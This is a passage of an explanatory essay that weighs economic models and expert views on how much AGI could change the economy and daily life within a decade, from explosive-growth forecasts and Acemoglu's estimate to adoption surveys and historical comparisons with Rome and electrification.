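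Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when the loop would accelerate. Suppose that multiplying every input people can make more of by 2 multiplies output by 2^b. Growth keeps getting faster if

r + b > 1,

where r is the returns to research, as in the models of AI software. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.32, because ideas have become so much harder to find. But b would be about 1 if AI could do all the work, so the condition holds easily. If land, which nobody can make more of, were responsible for 10% of output, b would be 0.9, and the condition would still hold.

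Their simpler model leaves out new ideas and asks how cheap an AI worker has to be. They find that the economy grows by at least 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, the price of enough chips to do as much computation as a human brain. A savings rate of 20% is then enough, and many Western countries have managed that.

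This price doesn't include a robot body. If every AI worker also needed its own $30,000 robot, the savings rate would have to be 43%. But a robot that never sleeps can do the work of about four people, which lowers the required rate to 26%. The result is therefore fairly robust to the cost of robots, but it depends much more on the assumption that AI can do a person's whole job with no more computation than a brain uses, which nobody has shown.

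Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100. They count growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous record by 30% in just one year. The comparison with Ancient Rome would require about ten such years in a row, which should be less likely.

Later models include more of the intermediate steps. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects spending on chips to AI's abilities, those abilities to the share of work AI can do, and that share to investment and growth. It also includes adjustment costs, which make building many factories quickly more expensive. Users can change the assumptions and see how the results change, so the model is more useful for comparing opinions than for deciding which is right.

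### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, starts from the work that AI is already known to affect. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the formula

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving.

According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical response to the paper, Acemoglu took the share from two earlier studies. One found that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other suggested that companies would find AI worth using for 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of the economy. If AI lowered the cost of that work by 11%, productivity would rise by about 0.5% in total.

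Acemoglu's published estimate is close to that. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports it as a productivity gain of about 0.05% a year for ten years, with GDP 1.1% to 1.6% higher at the end.

The formula is sensible for a tool that makes some office work cheaper, and other economists have adopted it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied it to newer evidence, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. But the result can depend heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his figure.

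But the formula can't test the claim that AI will transform the economy, because it is an approximation for small changes and gives a small answer whatever one believes about AGI. Even if AI did every task for free, multiplying a share of 100% by a saving of 100% would only double productivity. Acemoglu's critics also complain that he leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth, and Binder says his estimate essentially assumes that AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level for ten years.

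### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes powerful AI more seriously but still expects slow growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the weak-link idea to the whole economy. If each job depends on many different tasks, improving only some of them soon stops helping.

They calculate the most that output could rise if AI did some of today's work infinitely well:

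largest possible output = present output × (1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where the share is that work's part of GDP and σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only 2% larger. Desk work makes up about a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and with that value, doing all desk work infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

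This calculation assumes that former desk workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the number of people in those jobs would double. With σ still at 0.3, output would rise by almost half. If companies also doubled their equipment, output would be about 2.4 times as high. Accountants would need time to become good electricians, but these gains matter over a decade.

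Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their main simulations, which run for many decades. They consider two futures:

- If machines keep taking over work at the pace of the past 70 years, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed the same.
- If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, where machines have improved fastest, growth reaches 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the work.

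In the first future, whether machines will eventually do everything hardly matters for the next 75 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that growth doesn't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this is the main reason the two groups disagree.

The historical evidence behind these simulations is weaker than the precise dates suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research what share of tasks machines had taken over each year since 1950, a measurement they call "heroic". Using ChatGPT's figures, they find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was actually half as fast as those figures show, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

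Their simulations also assume that automation will follow the historical pattern of either the economy or the computer industry. Bayesian Investor disputes this assumption in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), citing 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest path in their work. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

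#### What if people still have to do 5% of the work?

Binder makes a good argument that production could grow a lot while a few tasks still need people. If people are needed for only one task in 20, everyone can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, even if the task is essential.

By the same reasoning, production could rise 14-fold if people were needed for no more than about 7% of present work. If they were needed for 20%, it could rise only fivefold unless they also became more productive. The remaining work would also need to be something most people could learn, because a shortage of surgeons can last a long time even when millions of office workers are looking for jobs.

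### Energy, land, law and demand

Energy is the most serious physical limit. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal reserves could support much more growth, but burning them would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries would grow more slowly, at most about 57% a year even if people consumed none of its output. That figure may be too high, because Binder assumed four hours of battery storage and later agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

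The world uses about 20 terawatts of power on average. By a rough calculation, if energy use grew in step with output, solar panels covering an area about the size of Australia could supply a 14-fold rise. A 500-fold rise, the low estimate of growth in total output since Roman times, would need panels on nearly twice as much land as exists. Better efficiency or nuclear power could greatly reduce the land needed, but it is hard to imagine output doubling every year for ten years without much better technology than Binder assumes.

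Regulation could slow growth at every step, from permits for power lines to rules about robots in hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think that stopping explosive growth this way would probably require lasting cooperation between countries, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer. Binder makes the same argument about American states. This is a good argument that rules won't prevent growth forever, but it gives much weaker support to the claim about the decade after AGI, because a delay of a few years would make that claim false. In Binder's model, if new equipment takes a year to arrive, energy production takes nearly six years to double for the first time, even if people reinvest half of what they produce.

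People might also not want so much more stuff. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is close to the 14-fold Roman figure, so ordinary wants could support much of that growth, but they are a poor explanation for a 500-fold rise. Another reader suggested that arms races could have no such limit, which may be true but would be a less attractive future.

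### What ten years of growth would do

The next table shows how much larger the economy would be after ten years of steady growth. It assumes a constant population, so output per person grows at the same rate.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after ten years | Change since Rome that it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | Neither |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | Neither |
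| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | Neither |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Output per person (14-fold), almost exactly |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | Output per person and total output (500- to 800-fold) |

Acemoglu's estimate would barely change the first row. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, the 2030s fall between the second and third rows, and people become about twice as rich over the decade. If machines take over every task, the same model reaches the Roman figure in the 2050s.

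Growth of 1,000% a year means doubling every three and a half months. Binder's highest estimate for present methods, with free labour and every plant running nonstop, is just under 300%. Growth of 1,000% would therefore require new kinds of machines that can copy themselves much faster than factories can.

Forecasts differ so much mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about how much work machines will take over, and how soon. Acemoglu assumes machines will take over about 5% of work within ten years. Jones and Tonetti assume that the share rises gradually, as it has in the past. Binder assumes that machines can do all of it from the start. Changing only this assumption would close most of the gap between one forecast and another. The value of σ matters a lot while people still do much of the work, but not once machines can do everything.

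Binder measures physical output and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP, which can grow much more slowly. Suppose people spend 40% of their money on factory goods and 60% on services that only people can provide. If the supply of goods doubles, GDP rises by about 40%. But if goods become so cheap that people spend only 4% of their money on them, another doubling adds only 4%. Binder and Jones could both be right, because the number of machines could keep doubling every year while GDP grew slowly.

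### Do productivity figures favour either side?

American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, and AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP. This is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with nearly any other. If growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point in a given year, even a ten-year average is uncertain by about 0.3 points, which is six times the effect Acemoglu predicts.

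The figures also fit Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, in which growth hardly changes for decades. Their faster scenario doesn't fit the current figures because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, but it could describe a later period if AI begins to improve the rest of the economy as quickly as computers have improved.

People who expect an industrial explosion don't expect it to show up in productivity until machines can replace most workers, so present data is weak evidence for or against their view. Their theory does predict which industries should grow first. In Binder's model, production of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, while energy production takes years to double.

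## Which parts of life would change within a decade, and which would not?

Ten years of very fast progress would probably change people's work, medicine and possessions far more than their laws and governments, and would have the least effect on what they care about. Even work and possessions would change only as fast as businesses and households adopted what AI made possible. So far they have been quick to try AI but slow to change how they work, though hardly any have had access to an AI that can do a whole job.

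### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and about 200 days later somebody tests an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which really lasted 13 days in 1962, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

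Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

If everything ran ten times as fast, including people's thoughts, none of this would matter. The president's 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours, and history would take the same course. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it is a philosophical question whether such a speed-up would make any meaningful difference.

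AI would speed up technological development, but people would still think and make decisions at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention, argue about it and decide what to do.

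Fixed schedules would make this worse. Calvin Coolidge began a four-year term as US president in March 1925. In the compressed decade, that term would include the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the Cuban missile crisis, and he would leave office a few months before the moon landing. Voters could not have replaced him until November 1928, weeks after the missile crisis. Courts would also fall behind, since judges in a three-year lawsuit would be ruling on technology that was, by our standards, 30 years out of date.

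Wiblin asked MacAskill whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would be anywhere near enough. The more obvious remedy is to let AI give advice or make decisions. He expects companies to do this much sooner than governments, which have procurement rules, worry about data privacy and need legitimacy. AI might end up running some companies. If he is right, legislatures would fall further behind the companies they regulate.

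This unevenness also counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's starting picture, which compresses the social changes between 1925 and 2025 tenfold along with the inventions. Social changes such as decolonisation and feminism account for much of the difference between those years. But the people behind those movements needed years to organise and persuade, and often had to wait for a generation that had grown up with the new ideas. Someone who is 50 when AGI arrives will be only 60 a decade later, with most of the same opinions. A century of technology in ten years would therefore probably bring much less than a century of social change.

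### Would Cicero settle in?

Erik Hoel doubts that even two thousand years have changed what matters most. In 2021 he wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective that if Cicero came to our time, he would marvel at the technology for a while, then start comparing Donald Trump with Sulla, the general who marched on Rome and made himself dictator. We still argue, as the Romans did, about inequality and how to keep a republic working.

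Rome's distance from us can be *material* (tools, food, medicine and comfort), *institutional* (law, government, work and family) or in *human concerns* (what people love, fear and want). Hoel's objection is most convincing for human concerns. When Cicero's daughter Tullia died in 45 BC, he wrote letters about his grief that a bereaved parent today would understand.

The comparison with Cicero is less convincing for institutions. He owned slaves, and he would have been astonished by a country where nobody may own a person and where women vote and govern. Choosing him as the visitor also makes today's world seem more familiar, because a rich lawyer and politician would find plenty of people like himself here, while a slave from a Sicilian farm would recognise much less.

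One participant in *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion, similarly noted that Rome already had overweight office workers, but that swapping the numbers of office workers and farmers produces a fundamentally different society. He also asked readers how many of their parents and siblings had died by age 18. Far fewer children now experience a death in the family, though it may feel the same as it always did.

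AGI could most directly widen the gap in material life between today and a decade after its arrival, as far as limits on experiments, factories and energy allow. We can explore whether it could do more by imagining changes larger than any since Roman times and asking how Cicero would react to them.

The end of paid work would be a huge change for most people today, whose jobs largely determine where they live, whom they meet and how much respect they get. Cicero would probably accept it more easily than we would, because men of his class lived on land that other people worked, and he wrote that a hired labourer's wage was a token of slavery. He would be surprised that everybody could live like a senator, but he would recognise the quarrel over who should get what, since Roman politicians fought bitterly over free grain for citizens. So the end of paid work could transform institutions even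 if Hoel is largely right about human concerns.

Much longer lives would be a stronger challenge to Hoel's view, though mostly after the decade was over. No one could reach 150 within ten years, but new medicine could change how long people expect to live. A woman of 60 who believed she would live to 150 might start a new career or leave her marriage, and her children might stop counting on an inheritance. They would have less use for Cicero's essay consoling readers about old age. Hoel himself forecast that by 2050 the rich might gain decades of good health, but that there would be no immortality pill.

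Digital minds would be stranger still. These are AI systems, or simulated people, with experiences of their own, and nobody knows whether they are possible. Cicero would find some of this familiar, because Roman law treated some thinking beings as property, and some slaves ran their owners' businesses. But nobody in Rome could be copied, and Hoel's argument begins to fail here. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that somebody could restore a digital person from a saved copy, so a digital person who wanted to leave an unbearable situation for good might need a legal right not to be reloaded. If a voter could make a million copies of herself overnight, it isn't clear what "one person, one vote" would mean, or how anyone would mourn one of the copies.

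Hoel's view would fail completely if people changed human nature. In the LessWrong discussion, the main defender of a view like Hoel's agreed that cheap, safe drugs that kept people very happy for long periods would count as a fundamental change, but said nothing since Rome had. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology that shapes people's preferences to come late in a technology explosion, so it probably wouldn't arrive in the first ten years.

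Hoel's objection doesn't refute the Roman comparison, though. If Cicero would soon feel at home here, then someone from the 2020s might soon feel at home in a world as remote from ours as ours is from Rome. Hoel gives a good reason to expect such a world to feel less strange, but not to think it can't arrive in a decade.

His trust in slow trends has held up less well. In 2021, his predictions for 2050 included AI that would manage people's calendars and help them write and make presentations. Companies were selling such systems within about three years, much sooner than his date suggested.

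### The long wait for electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. They treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank presentation of their argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide AI's development and adoption into four stages. Developers create a capable model. They or others then turn it into useful products. People learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although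 the cost of not modernising it is well known.

Electricity is their main comparison. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, and most people could see that electricity would change the world. Yet more than half of American households and factories didn't have it until 1925, according to *What Will the “Electrification” of AI Look Like?*, which retells an account by the economist Avi Goldfarb. In a steam-powered factory, the machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and new habits.

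Americans took 45 years after the patent to bring electricity to half of homes and factories. Even if they had done it in ten, many factories would still have had the wrong layout for electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a part of the job that isn't causing the delay, because earlier technology has already improved the easy parts. AI can also feed an arms race. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many pages, the judge has more to read and the client may be no better off.

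They told the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would look "pretty much like" 2025. Daily life in late 2026 mostly fits that prediction, despite the proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. They also say a breakthrough in what AI can do shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because their view is about adoption. That is consistent, but it means only evidence about AI's use and its effects can test it. They concede in a note that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

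### Many users, few changes

People have tried AI quickly. Anthropic (2025) reports that AI reached in two years the level of use that the internet took about five to reach. At one elite college, 80% of students were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) gives two likely reasons: students already had the devices and could use AI for free.

Surveys of businesses give very different answers about AI, partly because they ask different people. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, and its results appear in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports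 a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. Those owners are probably keener on AI than most.

| Who uses AI | Share | How much they use it |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, autumn 2026 (Kent Applied) | 24.6% | Not given |
| US firms with at least 250 staff, October 2026 (Willison) | 40.7% | Not given |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% | Executives average 1.5 hours a week |
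| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 (The Tribune) | 86% | 15% have fully built it into their main operations |
| US employees, 2025 (Anthropic) | 40% | Not given |
| US adults (Narayanan) | 40% | AI helps with 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours |

The Census figure for all businesses was 17.3% in November 2025. If it kept rising at the same pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT came out. That is far faster than electricity spread, but the right-hand column supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, less than half a percent a year.

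Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of people having access to AI but not using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. But use jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which picked the right model automatically. That supports the case for faster change. Still, the obstacle was a menu, which OpenAI removed with a software update, and nobody can remove a licensing law or a three-year court case that way.

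### What if firms could hire AI?

All these surveys are about AI as a tool. Organisations usually have to reorganise around a new tool, as factories did with electric motors, whereas a good new employee learns how the office works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the counterargument that highly capable AI could likewise adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own adoption.

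Suppose an insurance company has 200 people handling claims. To benefit from a chatbot, the company has to train them, rewrite its procedures and decide who checks what. An AI that could do a claims handler's whole job would instead need a login and a manager. If it could also do the manager's job, much of the third stage and part of the fourth would disappear.

AI workers could also start new firms, which would have no established routines to change. If these firms began with 1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would pass half in the sixth year. If they doubled it every two years, they would have about a third after ten. How fast they grew would depend on things like licences, customers' trust and whether the law let a company operate without a person who could be sued.

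There is little direct evidence about AI workers yet. Of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who use AI, only 18% use agents and 12% have custom-built tools, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

Programming and driving offer the closest evidence of how quickly AGI might change daily life. Most software developers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which supports the case for rapid change. But software is an easy case, because programmers can test the results easily and need no licence. A self-driving taxi does a person's whole job, uses existing roads and requires passengers to learn nothing new. Yet the same report cites experts who expect self-driving vehicles to still be in limited use in 2030 because of public resistance, infrastructure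 and regulation. Part of the delay came from the technology itself, but even cars that drive well need a city's permission to operate.

The reply is therefore convincing for office work in lightly regulated industries, but much less so for medicine, transport, schools and government. Some people's office jobs could become unrecognizable over the decade while their children's schools hardly change.

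### Would people notice?

If output per person rose 14-fold in ten years, it would grow about as much each year as it now does in 13 years. People would surely notice such fast growth, but they might not agree about what it meant. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI seems modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

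Narayanan and Kapoor think AI seems to be spreading faster than it is because each new ability reaches everyone at once. In the 1990s, people could put off thinking about the internet until they could afford a computer. Now they hear about a new use for AI and have to decide the same day whether to try it, and they usually decide not to. So a person can be tired of AI news and still do her job much as she did in 2022.

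People could just as easily underestimate the change, because they get used to improvements and soon compare each year only with the one before. Someone who lived through all ten years would have learned each new thing in turn and might feel that life had been hectic but continuous.

Someone who slept through the decade would see all the changes at once, like Urban's time traveller. She might find that her profession no longer existed, that doctors could cure her sister's illness and that the news took more than an afternoon to explain. But most of the city's buildings would be the same, people would speak the same language, and her sister, ten years older, would remember the day she fell asleep.

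Rome seems remote partly because its people are all dead and hardly anyone speaks Latin. However fast growth was in the decade after AGI, most adults would still remember the 2020s clearly, and many would have much the same relationships with their relatives. The comparison would better suit a child born in the year AGI arrived, who would know the 2020s only from recordings and from what older people told her.
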